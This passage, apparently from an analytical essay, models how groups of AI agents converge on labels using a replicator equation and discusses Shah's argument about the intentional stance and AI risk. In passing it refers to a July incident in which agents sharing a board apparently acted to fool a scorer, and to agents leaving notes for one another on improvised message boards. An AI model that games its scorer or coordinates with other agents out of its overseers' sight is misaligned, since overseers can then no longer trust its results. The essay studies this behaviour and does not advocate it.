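where $w_k$ is the "assertion strength" of the model that started with label $k$, and one unit of $\tau$ is the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. A model with a strength of zero says each label as often as it appears in its memory. A strong model says the most common label more often than that. This is a replicator equation, like the one for the bees, except that a label's advantage grows with its share, whereas a nest site's quality stays the same.

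For Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, the researchers estimated strengths of 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52 for the large, medium and small models. When all three labels are equally common, the terms $w_k x_k$ are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and their average is 1.02. Each label's growth rate is its term minus this average, so per unit of time the large model's label grows by 13%, the medium one's grows by 5%, and the small one's shrinks by 18%. The strongest label can still lose if another gets an early lead by chance. If only the large and small models' labels compete, the small model's label wins, according to the equation, once its share passes 3.44/(3.44 + 2.52), or 58%.

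The large Gemma model's label won 78% of the trials. Random guessing among three labels has an average log loss of 1.58 bits per trial, while a forecast that uses this percentage and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 0.98. Knowing who the members are therefore improves the forecast, but the researchers estimated the strengths from the same runs they used to test the equation. The equation's predictions of how the group would change in each round had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured changes, so they account for about 42% of the variation. A stronger test would measure each model's strength by giving a single copy various memories and recording its output, then predict the winner in groups the researchers had never run.

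The equation describes the whole group with three shares, but the strengths in it are those of the member models. Like the population model of the bees, it is therefore compatible with a component-level description. Minegishi and colleagues did not compare the predictions of a one-agent model with those of a model of the 24 agents, and neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues made such a comparison for the agents in July.

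A laboratory could compare the two descriptions in a harmless version of the July setting. It could give many copies of one model puzzles, some of them impossible, and let half of the groups share a board. It could then use each description to predict who would do what if it stopped the busiest members of some groups and delayed the messages in others, before making those changes. A group with one model and similar tasks but no board would show how much of the common behaviour comes from shared origin alone.

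### When conditions change

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a problem for any such comparison in an online exchange about Dennett's intentional stance. He agreed that the stance explains what people mean when they call something an agent, but thought it could not support arguments about the risks of AI. These arguments claim that an AI system will behave in some new way after its release, and that this could end in human extinction. The usual explanation is that the system will be an agent pursuing the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means something whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts, we need a reason to expect the prediction to hold in circumstances nobody has observed, since all the stance's correct predictions so far were in situations where humans did not go extinct.

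Shah concluded that the argument needs something more, such as knowledge of how the system works inside, trends measured across many systems, or an analysis of what kinds of behaviour training tends to produce. Another participant replied that we can require an intentional model to predict correctly in new situations as well as old ones. Building such a model would require assumptions about the system's design and training, but these would add to the intentional stance rather than replace it.

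The two are closer than they sound, because both require more than a good fit to past behaviour. Testing on held-out data is only a partial remedy. If we fit a model to the July agents' first three days and test it on the next two, we learn only whether it predicts these agents, with these tasks and this board. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and no score on the July data could answer that.

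Describing the group as copies has an advantage under new conditions, because it refers to things that persist when the tasks change. "Agents trained in this way leave notes for one another when they get stuck" makes a prediction about agents doing other work, while "The swarm wants to fool the scorer" does not. OpenAI describes a case that fits the prediction. In May, during training on a task unrelated to hacking, an agent that could not open a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it, and others later added their own requests. Even this description may be too narrow. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the habit may depend less on OpenAI's training than on giving many capable agents hard tasks and a place to write.
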